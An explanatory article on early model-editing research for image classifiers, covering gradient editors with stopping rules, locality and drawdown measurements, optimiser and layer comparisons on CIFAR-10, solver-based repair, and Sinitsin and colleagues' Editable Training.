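# Correcting errors in trained image classifiers before language-model editing, 2019 to 2021

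## Correcting a trained network without retraining it

Model editing changes what a trained neural network outputs on chosen inputs, without retraining it or changing its outputs on other inputs. It is needed because deployed networks make mistakes, and a single mistake can have serious consequences. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Facebook's translation system, which mistranslated "good morning" as "attack them", leading to an arrest.

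Several research groups worked on this problem between 2019 and 2021. Most of the early experiments were on image classifiers, though Sinitsin and colleagues also edited a translation system, and a study of fine-tuning with bounded weight changes used only text models. In this research, the base model is the trained network before any correction. An edit is a change to the base model that is meant to alter its output on a chosen input or set of inputs. An editor is the procedure that takes the base model and a requested correction and returns the edited model.

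### From weights to a predicted class

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. A neural network computes these probabilities in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights and adds up the products. Most layers then replace negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU. The weights are the network's parameters, and training finds good values for them.

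The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy network with one input number and two classes. On the input 1, the last layer before the output holds the values 10 and 1, and the class scores are 11 and −11, so the network predicts class 1 with near certainty. Suppose the right answer is class 2. Changing the weight that multiplies 10 in the first score, from 1 to −1.21, corrects the prediction. The first score becomes 10 × (−1.21) + 1 = −11.1, which is just below −11, and softmax gives class 2 a probability of about 52%.

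The toy network has no constant terms, so doubling a positive input doubles every number inside the network. On the input 2, the scores were 22 and −22 before the edit and are −22.2 and −22 after it. The edit was meant to change only the prediction for the input 1, but it moves all positive inputs from class 1 to class 2. Changing one weight in a real network with millions of weights rarely does such complete damage, but the cause is the same. As Sinitsin and colleagues observe, the prediction for a single input depends on all the parameters in most architectures, so changing any weight to correct one prediction also affects others.

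Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the examples. If class 2 is correct in the toy network, the loss on the input 1 is about 22 before the edit and about 0.64 after it. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

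θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss, and α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats this step over a large set of labelled examples.

### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Fine-tuning continues training from a network's existing weights, using a small amount of new data. It can correct a misclassified photograph by pairing the photograph with the right label and applying gradient steps until the prediction changes. However, the loss is then computed only on the new example, so it does not measure any increase in errors on other photographs.

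Networks that learn a new task in this way tend to get worse at older ones, an effect that researchers described as early as 1989 and call catastrophic forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measures it as the loss on the old data after fine-tuning minus the loss before. The paper also derives a bound on the forgetting that one step can cause, which grows with the learning rate and with the square root of the current training loss. The bound therefore allows more forgetting when the loss is high, as it always is at the start of correcting a confident mistake.

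An extreme example comes from Transformers, text models that represent a text as a sequence of word pieces and compute a representation of each piece that draws on the others. A Transformer trained to fill in a masked word returns a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, so it is in effect a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned such models only on a set of changed facts. Accuracy was high on the changed facts but fell to almost zero on the others.

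Counting wrong answers is one way to register such damage. A finer one is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(c) log [p(c) / q(c)]

The sum runs over all classes c. The divergence is zero when the distributions are equal, and it grows when q assigns little probability to classes that are likely under p. Suppose a base model assigns 90% and 10% to two classes, and the edited model assigns 60% and 40%. The predicted label stays the same, but the KL divergence is about 0.23. Several editing methods use this quantity, with p from the base model and q from the edited one, to limit an edit's effect on other inputs.

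Later evidence indicates that KL divergence from the base model tracks forgetting, at least in simple settings. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing together, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. This divergence predicted how much accuracy the network lost on clothing, with a quadratic curve accounting for 96% of the variation. In language models the figure was 71%. However, they measured the divergence on the new task, whereas editing usually requires measuring it on the inputs that should not change. The relation also seems to depend on the data. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation between divergence and forgetting on one dataset and often a negative one on another, based on only six measurements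 for each pairing of model and task.

### Two workarounds

Sinitsin and colleagues name two workarounds that practitioners already used. One is to add examples of the mistake to the original training data and train the network from scratch, which is expensive. Refaeli and Katz point out that retraining may also change the network a good deal and introduce errors on inputs it used to handle correctly, and that the original data may be unavailable for privacy reasons. For text, somebody would also have to find and rewrite every passage in the training data that supports the outdated fact, which Zhu and colleagues call highly non-trivial. Even then, they argue, one should expect the retrained model to get the new fact right only about as often as any other fact.

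The other workaround is a lookup table that lists problem inputs with their correct answers and replaces the network's output whenever it receives one of those inputs. A table takes little compute, always returns the requested answer on a listed input, and leaves every other prediction unchanged. But it only works on inputs that match the list, so the network repeats its mistake when given a photograph of the same object from another angle or a paraphrase of the same question.

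An editor has to meet three requirements. Reliability means that the edited model gives the requested output on the edited input. Locality means that predictions on unrelated inputs stay the same. The control set is the set of unrelated inputs used to count unwanted changes. Generalisation means that the correction also holds for equivalent inputs, such as a photograph of the same subject from another angle. A lookup table meets the first two requirements perfectly but does not generalise.

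Sinitsin and colleagues set three formal requirements for an editor: reliability, locality and efficiency in time and memory. Generalisation is not among them, even though they criticised the lookup table for lacking it and tested for it in one experiment. A lookup table would meet all three requirements, but their definition excludes it because an editor must also return new weights for the same network.

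### Three problems under similar names

Papers from 2019 to 2021 use the terms "patching", "editing" and "modifying" a model to describe at least three different problems.

Sinitsin and colleagues start from one wrong prediction. An edit request consists of an input and its correct label, and the edited model should return that label while changing as few predictions as possible on the control set. Those other predictions are compared with the base model's predictions rather than with the true labels, so a perfectly local edit also preserves the base model's mistakes on unrelated photographs.

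Zhu and colleagues consider a language model that has memorised a collection of facts F, a part of which, S, someone wants to replace with new facts M. The edited model should store (F \ S) ∪ M, meaning M and everything in F except S. In their example, the model completes "The marathon world record is held by" with "Eliud Kipchoge". That answer was right when the model learned it but becomes wrong once another runner breaks the record, so the edit has to contradict something the model learned correctly. Zhu and colleagues note that this distinguishes their task from continual learning, in which a network learns one task after another and new material need not conflict with old. Editing is also harder because each fact is spread over many weights and each weight can serve many facts.

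*Model Patching* (Goel, Gu and colleagues, 2020) addresses classifiers that perform poorly on a subgroup, a part of a class that shares some feature irrelevant to the label. In a widely used collection of skin images, for example, classifiers are more accurate on harmless lesions with a visible bandage than on harmless lesions without one. The network has learned to associate colourful bandages with the harmless class, which is dangerous when the lesion under the bandage is malignant. The fault concerns the whole subgroup, so a list of individual photographs cannot capture it. The aim is to raise accuracy on the worst-performing subgroup and to narrow the gap between subgroups of the same class.

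Single corrections and sets of facts differ mostly in number. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, treat them as individual and batch versions of one task, which seems fair. Correcting subgroup failures is less similar to either. Goel and colleagues train the classifier on the original images plus artificial ones, and their training objective has no term that keeps the new predictions close to those of the base model. By the standards of Sinitsin and colleagues, this is closer to the workaround of retraining on enlarged data than to an edit. It is still a reasonable choice, because a classifier that relies on bandages should change its predictions on many images.

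### The order of events

*Editable Neural Networks*, by Sinitsin and colleagues, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020, though its abstract was public by 8 October 2019. The method trains a network so that later gradient corrections do less damage. In a paper dated 18 August 2020, Goel and colleagues at Stanford retrain a classifier on images that a second network has converted from one subgroup to another. In a paper dated 2 December 2020, Zhu and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Google Research propose fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights may move.

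Two editors for language models followed in 2021. In April, *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) presented KnowledgeEditor, a second network trained to produce the weight change for a requested edit. In October, *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presented MEND, which transforms the ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a more targeted change and works on models with more than 10 billion parameters. De Cao and colleagues name the work of Sinitsin and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues as the earlier attempts at their problem, and Mitchell and colleagues cite Sinitsin and colleagues for the need to patch models after deployment.

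Other researchers, many of them in software engineering and verification, also worked on repair in these years. Solver-based repair expresses the correction as mathematical constraints on the weights and computes a change that satisfies them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (August 2019) did this in *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* for whole regions of the input space of an aircraft collision-avoidance network. Search-based repair picks out suspect weights and tries new values for them. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) used it in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* to cut the most frequent type of misclassification in one image classifier by 27.5%. Rule rewriting changes a layer so that the network processes one concept as it does another, for example a snow-covered road as a plain road. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) adapted it in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction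 rules* from work on image generators by Bau (2020).

Mazzia and colleagues credit Sinitsin and colleagues with introducing the editing problem. That may be right for the literature that led to language-model editors, but Sotoudeh and Thakur were already writing about "patching" a trained network in August 2019.

Researchers are still developing ways to repair image classifiers, and side effects are still a difficulty. In *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, You, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested 16 methods, including that of Sinitsin and colleagues, under the same set-up on five image datasets. No method was best at repairing errors while also raising overall accuracy and preserving robustness, fairness and previously correct predictions. *RepTran* (2026) applies search-based repair to Transformers. It describes repair and full retraining as complementary, with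 retraining used for overall improvement when time and data allow, and repair used for controlled changes when they do not.

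## Writing a correction as a constraint and meeting it by gradient steps

Sinitsin and colleagues write a correction as a condition on the network's weights and stop taking gradient steps as soon as the condition holds. Ordinary fine-tuning on a single corrected example has no obvious stopping point. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the steps can continue long after the prediction has changed, and each one may alter other predictions.

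### The editor function

In their formalism an editor is a function:

θ̂ = Edit(θ, l_e)

It takes the base model's weights θ and a function l_e that expresses the requested correction, and it returns new weights θ̂ for which l_e(θ̂) ≤ 0. If a classifier should assign the label y_ref to the input x, the function is

l_e(θ̂) = maxᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, θ̂) − log p(y_ref | x, θ̂)

The first term is the log-probability of the class the model ranks highest, and the second is the log-probability of the wanted class. The difference is positive while another class ranks higher and zero once the wanted class ranks first. Sinitsin and colleagues use the same form in their translation system to compare the wanted translation with a list of likely alternatives.

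Both log-probabilities contain the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so l_e is the highest class score minus the score of the desired class. In the toy network with scores of 11 and −11, l_e is 22 before the edit and zero after it.

This is a weak condition. The toy network satisfies it with a probability of only 52% for the right class, so a slightly different input could easily be misclassified. Later work often sets a stricter one. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran their comparison methods until the cross-entropy on the edited image fell below 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of about 99%, or until they had taken 100 steps. Such an edit has a wider safety margin, but it usually has to change the weights more.

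Two of the three requirements, reliability and locality, have a more exact form in this notation. A reliable editor guarantees l_e(θ̂) ≤ 0 for every correction of the chosen kind. Locality, for a classifier f and a control set X_c, means making this quantity as small as possible:

E_{x∈X_c} 1[f(x, θ̂) ≠ f(x, θ)]

The bracket is 1 when the edited and base models predict different classes and 0 otherwise, so the average is the share of control inputs whose prediction changes. Reliability is a strict condition in this scheme, whereas locality only means keeping that share as small as possible, with no upper limit. Mitchell and colleagues later kept all three requirements for language-model editors and added generalisation.

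### Gradient steps with a stopping rule

The simplest editor applies gradient descent to l_e. Sinitsin and colleagues define it recursively, with a learning rate α and a budget of k steps:

Edit_α^k(θ, l_e) = θ, if l_e(θ) ≤ 0 or k = 0

Edit_α^k(θ, l_e) = Edit_α^(k−1)(θ − α∇l_e(θ), l_e), otherwise

The procedure checks whether the constraint holds and, if it does, returns the current weights. Otherwise, it takes one gradient descent step on l_e and checks again, repeating until the constraint holds or the step budget runs out. If the budget runs out, it returns the weights it has reached, even if the prediction is still wrong. The gradient editor therefore does not strictly meet the reliability requirement, so experiments have to report how often it succeeds.

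Nothing in the rule refers to the control set either. The only protection for other predictions is that the editor stops early.

### A worked example

A logistic model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, positive and negative, is small enough to work through by hand. Its score is the weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals the log-probability of the positive class minus that of the negative class. The model predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. For a request to predict "positive", l_e is therefore minus the score when the score is negative, and zero otherwise.

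Suppose the weights are (1, −1) and the model wrongly assigns the input (1, 2) to the negative class, with a score of 1 − 2 = −1. The gradient of l_e with respect to the weights is minus the input, so each gradient step adds α times the input to the weights. With α = 0.15, the editor needs two steps:

| Steps taken | Weights | Score of (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| 1 | (1.15, −0.7) | −0.25 |
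| 2 | (1.3, −0.4) | 0.5 |

In total the edit has added 0.3 × (1, 2) to the weights. The score of any other input therefore moves by 0.3 times its dot product with (1, 2):

| Other input | Dot product with (1, 2) | Score before | Score after | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 1.7 | still positive |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | still positive |
| (2, 3) | 8 | −1 | 1.4 | changes to positive |

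The score of (2, 3) moves by 2.4, more than the edited input's score, which moves by 1.5. Stopping earlier would not have kept (2, 3) in its original class, because bringing the edited input to a score of zero takes at least 0.2 times (1, 2), and (2, 3) changes class at any multiple above 0.125.

No setting of the two weights can correct the prediction for (2, 3) and leave the other two predictions as they were. The input (2, 3) equals 5/3 × (1, 2) plus 1/3 × (1, −1), so its score is always the same weighted sum of their scores. If both of their scores are positive, its score must be positive too. Larger networks have many more weights and so more room to satisfy such demands together, but a gradient step on l_e is not chosen to do so.

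The change at (2, 3) is damage if the true class there is negative, because the edit has then introduced an error. If the true class is positive, the edit has corrected a second mistake of the same kind, which is the aim of generalisation. The locality formula counts the changed prediction in both cases if the input belongs to the control set.

The result also depends on the step size. With α = 0.01, ten steps raise the edited input's score only to −0.5, so an editor limited to ten steps fails. With α = 1, one step succeeds but overshoots to 4, and every other score moves more than three times as far as it did with α = 0.15.

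### From the linear model to a neural network

The dot product in this example is a special case of a more general relation. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, consider one gradient step on an input x and ask how the output f changes at another input x′. For a small learning rate η the change is approximately

f(x′, w⁺) − f(x′, w) ≈ −η (∂L/∂f) ⟨∇f(x′), ∇f(x)⟩

Here w and w⁺ are the weights before and after the step, and the angle brackets denote the dot product of the two gradients of f with respect to the weights. In a linear model these gradients are the inputs. In a neural network they also depend on which ReLU units are active, meaning which units receive a positive total input. For a two-layer network with random weights, He and Su derive that the relative change at x′ contains an extra factor, the share of the units active on x that are also active on x′,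 so an edit has less effect on an input that activates different units.

They tested the idea on two artificial datasets by correlating the distance between two points with the relative change in prediction. In ReLU networks the correlations were −0.97 and −0.92, so the effect of a step faded steadily with distance. In linear networks of the same size, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14.

This helps locality on distant inputs, but less on similar ones. Sinitsin and colleagues found that editing an ordinarily trained image classifier mostly caused errors on images from the class the edited image belonged to, so relabeling one photograph of a ship would mostly affect predictions for other photographs of ships.

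### Six update rules on CIFAR-10

The gradient only gives a direction, and optimisers turn it into a weight change in different ways. Sinitsin and colleagues compared six optimisers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The base model was a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, trained in the ordinary way, with a test error of 6.3%. They made 1,000 edits, each starting from the base model. Each edit was meant to make the model assign a test image a label drawn at random from the ten classes.

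They measured drawdown, defined here as the absolute difference between the test error before and after an edit, averaged over all edits. Because this is a net figure, new errors and new correct answers can cancel out. They tuned each rule for the lowest drawdown, requiring at least 95% of edits to succeed within ten steps, and they report each rule's results for the set of layers that gave the lowest drawdown.

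| Update rule | How it uses the gradient | Drawdown | Successful edits | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | as it is | 3.8% | 98.8% | 3.54 |
| Scaled gradient descent | divided by the length of the first gradient | 2.81% | 99.1% | 3.91 |
| RProp | only the sign for each weight | 1.99% | 100% | 2.99 |
| RMSProp | divided, for each weight, by its recent typical size | 1.77% | 100% | 3.11 |
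| Momentum | added to a fading sum of earlier steps | 2.42% | 96.0% | 5.60 |
| Adam | combines momentum with scaling for each weight | 19.4% | 100% | 3.86 |

Every rule reached the requested label in at least 96% of cases, usually in three to six steps. But the damage was large for a change to one image's label. A drawdown of 3.8% on 10,000 test images is a net change of about 380 errors.

RProp and RMSProp did about half as much damage as plain gradient descent. Their similar results are unsurprising, because this version of RMSProp starts its running average from the square of the first gradient. Its first step therefore keeps little more than the sign of each component, as in RProp, and the two methods have only about two further steps in which to diverge. It is less clear why such steps damage other predictions less. Sinitsin and colleagues say only that they found the resulting updates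 more robust.

They attribute the poor performance of momentum and Adam to the short runs. Momentum averages the direction over many steps, and an edit that ends after three or four steps provides too few to average. Consistent with this, when they stopped requiring Adam to use at least some momentum, tuning set the momentum to zero, which turned Adam into RMSProp.

However, the explanation does not really account for the 19.4%. It shows why momentum might not help, but Adam did five times as much damage as plain gradient descent. With the smallest momentum the tuning allowed, Adam should behave much like RMSProp. The accompanying text also describes both Adam and momentum as "smaller gains" over gradient descent, which is true only of momentum. Either that description or the figure is probably a mistake, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on this number.

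### The choice of layers

Part of the advantage of RMSProp comes from the layers it was allowed to change. A ResNet-18 has an initial layer, then four groups of layers that Sinitsin and colleagues call chains, and a final layer that computes the class scores. They repeated the comparison with edits confined to one chain at a time:

| Layers edited | Drawdown, gradient descent | Drawdown, RMSProp |
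|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 3.8% | 2.29% |
| Chain 1 | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Chain 2 | 7.7% | 1.85% |
| Chain 3 | 5.3% | 1.77% |
| Chain 4 | 4.76% | 1.99% |

When both rules can change the whole network, plain gradient descent does 3.8% damage and RMSProp does 2.29%. Restricting RMSProp to the third chain lowers its damage to 1.77%, but the same restriction makes plain gradient descent worse. The choice of chain also matters, since RMSProp does about thirteen times as much damage in the first chain as in the third. Editing fewer weights therefore does not by itself limit the damage.

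This is likely because all later layers build on what the first ones compute, so a change there affects almost every prediction. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repaired a different image classifier one layer at a time and also found much higher drawdown in some early layers and consistently low drawdown in later ones. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 12-layer vision Transformer on 100 photographs of volleyballs that it had mistaken for basketballs. The best balance between generalisation and locality again came from later layers, 8 to 10, and only from their feedforward parts, which process each patch of the image separately. Editing the attention parts, which exchange information between patches, harmed locality.

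This pattern does not always hold. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried editing every layer of three language models. Almost any layer could store the new facts, and later layers generally preserved the models' other abilities best, but for Qwen2.5-7B they chose layer 6 as the best place to edit. Anyone editing a new network still has to test which layer works best.

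### Replacing gradient steps with a solver

In the logistic model, classifying (1, 2) as positive requires w₁ + 2w₂ > 0. This constraint is linear, so a linear-programming solver can directly compute the smallest change that satisfies it, without gradient steps. This does not work for deep networks, because changing a weight can also change which ReLU units are active, so the output no longer depends linearly on the weight.

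Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this difficulty by using two copies of the network. One copy is frozen and determines which units are active, while the other computes the output and is the only one whose weights may change. The output is then linear in the weights of any single layer, so a solver can find the smallest change to that layer that meets all the requests, or prove that none exists. The drawback is that the repaired network has a different architecture from the original.

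"Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks" compares its linear-programming solver with gradient descent in the manner of Sinitsin and colleagues, run on all weights until the network classified every image in the repair set correctly. The network was SqueezeNet, a small classifier, restricted to nine classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The repair images came from Natural Adversarial Examples, a dataset of unaltered photographs that image networks often misclassify. Before repair, SqueezeNet classified 18.6% of the 752 images in these classes correctly. With repair sets of 100 to 752 images, gradient descent lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs by 8.2 to 15.4 percentage points, and the solver lowered it by 1.1 to 5.3. Repairing all 752 images took the solver eight and a half minutes and gradient descent at least 82 minutes.

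The comparison somewhat favors the solver because its figures are for the layer with the lowest drawdown, whereas the baseline changed all layers and used plain gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, switching to RMSProp and a well-chosen chain had cut that baseline's drawdown by more than half. The solver's advantage in reliability is clearer. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network that initially gave wrong outputs at 3 of the sampled repair points, gradient descent ended with 181 wrong, while the solver's repair was provably correct throughout the chosen regions.

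### One edit at a time

Each of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 edits started from an unedited base model. In practice, corrections accumulate, and a later one can undo an earlier one. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to give new answers to 1,000 factual questions, completing each edit before starting the next. By the end, the model still gave the requested answer for 96% of the last 200 questions but only 51% of the first 200.

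The remedy was to pass over all the edits repeatedly, as in ordinary training, instead of finishing them one by one. This change alone raised overall success from 75.3% to 99.7%. It requires keeping the earlier requests and training on them again whenever a new one arrives, which the gradient editor of Sinitsin and colleagues does not do.

### What random labels test

Random target labels can be assigned to any test image, so nobody has to collect real mistakes. They also test the editor on hard requests, where the classifier initially scores the target class far below its top prediction. An editor that succeeds on these requests can probably force almost any label on almost any image.

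However, few of these requests are corrections. With a base error of 6.3% and ten equally likely labels, only about 6 requests in 1,000 replace a wrong prediction with the right one, while about 84% turn a right answer into a wrong one. About 10% ask for the label that the model already predicts, so the editor returns the base model unchanged and the drawdown is zero. If the average includes those cases, the drawdown of plain gradient descent on the remaining requests is closer to 4.2% than to 3.8%.

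*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) makes a similar objection to tests of language-model editors. Almost all of these tests change true outputs into false ones, so they do not measure how well an editor fixes errors. The paper cites evidence from 2021 that injecting a falsehood into a language model is easier than correcting a mistaken belief.

The available evidence on side effects in image classifiers points the other way. Sinitsin and colleagues remark that a picture classified as a plane is far more likely to need the label "bird" than "truck". They therefore also tested edits that assign the true labels to Natural Adversarial Examples. The right class for these images is usually among the 100 that the network ranks highest, so the gap to close tends to be smaller than for a random class. They ran the edits on an ImageNet ResNet-18 that they had trained further to imitate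 its own original predictions. Random labels caused a drawdown of 2.80%, and true labels caused 1.62%. The edited images also differed, so the choice of label may not explain the whole difference. Still, the random-label figures on CIFAR-10 may well overstate the damage from real corrections.

Tests with random labels are least informative about generalisation. If an edit makes a classifier label one photograph of a frog as a truck, and it then labels other frogs as trucks too, nearly all of those changes are errors. When an edit corrects a real mistake, some of the changes to similar photographs are also corrections, which a test with random labels cannot measure.

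## Training a network so that later corrections do less damage

The gradient editor can be run on any trained network, but some networks are easier to edit well than others, so Sinitsin and colleagues also changed the training. Their method, Editable Training, makes practice edits during training and adjusts the weights so that the edits succeed and change few other predictions. The practice edits use made-up requests because nobody yet knows which mistakes the finished network will make.

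Editable Training is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer training process prepares a model so that a shorter inner learning process works better. A well-known example of meta-learning, published by Finn, Abbeel and Levine in 2017, looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task in a few gradient steps. Editable Training also looks for good starting weights, but its inner process is the gradient editor, and success includes leaving other predictions unchanged. It does not try to prevent mistakes, unlike adversarial training, which makes a network resistant to certain small changes in its inputs.

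### One step of Editable Training

On CIFAR-10, each training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled training images and compute the ordinary classification loss with the current weights θ.
2. Make up an edit request by drawing a training image and giving it a label chosen at random from the ten classes.
3. Run the gradient editor for at most k = 10 steps, stopping early if the network assigns the requested label. Call the resulting weights θ̂.
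4. Measure whether the edit succeeded and how much it changed the network's predictions on other images.
5. Combine these measurements with the ordinary loss, compute the gradient of the total with respect to θ, and update θ. The edited weights θ̂ have then served their purpose, and the next step starts from the updated θ.

The full objective has three terms:

Obj(θ, l_e) = L_base(θ) + c_edit · L_edit(θ) + c_loc · L_loc(θ)

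L_edit(θ) = max(0, l_e(Edit_α^k(θ, l_e)))

L_loc(θ) = E_{x∼p(x)} KL( p(y|x, θ) ‖ p(y|x, Edit_α^k(θ, l_e)) )

L_base is the ordinary loss, here cross-entropy. L_edit is zero if the edit succeeds within k steps. Otherwise, it is the remaining gap between the log-probabilities of the top class and the requested class. L_loc is the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the edit, averaged over inputs from the data. Unlike a count of changed labels, KL divergence is smooth, so training can reduce it gradually.

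L_edit rewards edits that finish within ten steps, but finishing in two earns no extra reward. The editor already succeeded in at least 96% of cases on an ordinarily trained network, so L_edit was probably zero for much of the training, and most of the effect probably came from L_loc. Consistent with this, the prepared networks often needed slightly more steps per edit than the ordinary one, but the edits damaged them less.

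The constants c_edit and c_loc set how much successful and local edits count in training, relative to ordinary accuracy. If both are large, edits improve but the network loses some accuracy. Sinitsin and colleagues found that if they are small enough, edits improve without reducing accuracy. They attribute this to most networks having more weights than their task requires, which leaves room to satisfy the extra terms. The useful values depend on the task; c_loc was 100 in the translation experiment but 0.01 or 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

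Training also adjusts the editor's settings, such as the learning rate α and the averaging constant of RMSProp. The network and the editor therefore adapt to each other, and the objective does not prepare the network for a different editor.

### Differentiating through the edit

The update to θ is harder to compute than in ordinary training, because L_edit depends on θ only through the edited weights, and L_loc depends on θ partly in that way. For an edit of one gradient step, the edited weights are

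θ̂ = θ − α∇l_e(θ)

For any loss L of the edited network, the chain rule then gives

∇_θ L(θ̂) = (I − αH) ∇L(θ̂)

Here I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of l_e at θ. H describes how the gradient of l_e changes with the weights, so this kind of calculation is said to use second-order gradients.

A network with a single weight shows what the extra factor does. Suppose l_e has slope 2 and second derivative 3 at the current weight, and α is 0.1. The edit lowers the weight by 0.2. If training first raises the weight by 0.01, the slope becomes 2.03 and the edit lowers the weight by 0.203. The edited weight ends up only 0.007 higher than it would have been without that training, which is 0.01 × (1 − 0.1 × 3). Without H, the calculation would treat the edit as a fixed shift. With many weights, training also uses H to change the direction of the edit, which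 largely determines which other predictions move.

Each step of an edit contributes one such factor. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so its full Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries. Software avoids building that matrix by recording the calculations of each editing step and working backward through them, as it does through a network's layers in ordinary training.

The update rule affects how much second-order information is available. RMSProp's first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each gradient component, and a tiny change in the weights rarely flips a sign, so most of this information must come from later steps.

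Recording and reversing the edits slows training. Editable Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10, even with edits limited to the third of the four chains of layers.

### Where the improvement can come from

In the two-input logistic model, prior training could not have changed the direction of an edit. A gradient step always adds a multiple of the edited input to the weights, so H is zero, and correcting (1, 2) always raises the score of (2, 3).

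A deeper network has more freedom. Its last layer works on features, the numbers that earlier layers compute from the input, and training can change those features. Suppose the logistic model is the last layer of such a network, with weights (1, −1), and two inputs reach it with the features in the left-hand column. Further training of the earlier layers could produce those on the right:

| | Features before preparation | Features after preparation |
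|---|---|---|
| Input to be edited | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Another input | (2, 3) | (−1, 0) |
| Score of each input | −1 | −1 |
| Dot product of the two | 8 | 0 |

Both columns have the same scores and therefore the same predictions before any edit, but the dot product has fallen from 8 to 0. With a learning rate of 0.6, two gradient steps on the last layer now raise the edited input's score from −1 to 0.2 and leave the other input's score at −1.

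The drawback of the same change is that a correction may no longer reach a second photograph of the same misclassified object. L_loc averages over inputs from the data, including any that are equivalent to the edited one, and no other term in the objective rewards generalisation. Editable Training could therefore, in principle, achieve locality by making each edit affect only the edited input. Sinitsin and colleagues tested on ImageNet whether this happens.

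### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 evaluation used the same test as the comparison of update rules, with 1,000 random labels. In the table, "penalty" means elastic weight consolidation, and test error was measured before any edit.

| Training | Editor | Layers edited | Drawdown | Test error | Average steps | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | RMSProp | Chain 3 | 1.77% | 6.3% | 3.11 | 100% |
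| Ordinary | Gradient descent with penalty | Chain 3 | 1.92% | 6.3% | 3.88 | 100% |
| Ordinary | RMSProp with penalty | Chain 3 | 1.24% | 6.3% | 4.03 | 98.1% |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.01 | Gradient descent | All | 1.42% | 6.34% | 3.39 | 100% |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.01 | Gradient descent | Chain 3 | 1.44% | 6.28% | 2.82 | 100% |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.01 | RMSProp | Chain 3 | 0.86% | 6.31% | 4.13 | 100% |
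| Editable, c_loc = 0.1 | RMSProp | Chain 3 | 0.65% | 7.19% | 4.76 | 100% |
| Editable | Condition vector | Chain 3 | 1.06% | 6.33% | – | 98.9% |

With RMSProp on the third chain, Editable Training cut the drawdown from 1.77% to 0.86% and left the test error almost unchanged. On 10,000 test images, that is a net change of about 86 errors per edit instead of 177. The drawdown fell even more with plain gradient descent on the same chain, from 5.3% to 1.44%.

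Raising c_loc to 0.1 lowered the drawdown further, to 0.65%, but raised the test error to 7.19%, so the smaller value is better for anyone who expects few corrections. After one edit, the network trained with the smaller value has an error of about 7.2%, compared with about 7.8% for the network trained with the larger one. If the damage from successive edits simply added up, the larger value would give a lower error only from the fifth edit onward.

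Elastic weight consolidation is a technique from continual learning that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2016. It leaves the training alone and adds a penalty to the edit, proportional to

Σᵢ Fᵢ (θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)²

where Fᵢ estimates how important weight i is to what the network already does. Important weights then resist change more than unimportant ones. The penalty and its gradient are zero at the start of an edit, when θ̂ equals θ, so it cannot influence the first step. With edits of about four steps it has little time to act.

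The penalty still reduced the drawdown of RMSProp from 1.77% to 1.24%, although nearly 2% of edits then failed. This is the fairest comparison for Editable Training, since anyone can add the penalty to an existing network without months of planning. The prepared network does about a third less damage than RMSProp with the penalty, and about half as much as RMSProp without it. Sinitsin and colleagues report no run that combines the two methods, though there is no obvious obstacle to doing so.

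The condition-vector variant edits without gradient steps. Sinitsin and colleagues adapted it from conditional neural processes, networks that adjust their predictions to a few examples supplied with the input. A small extra block, the encoder, computes a vector from the requested class and the third chain's output for the image to be edited. The network adds this vector to the third chain's output for every later input. When the vector is zero, the network behaves as an ordinary classifier. Training minimises the ordinary loss with a zero vector, and L_edit and L_loc with the encoder's vector.

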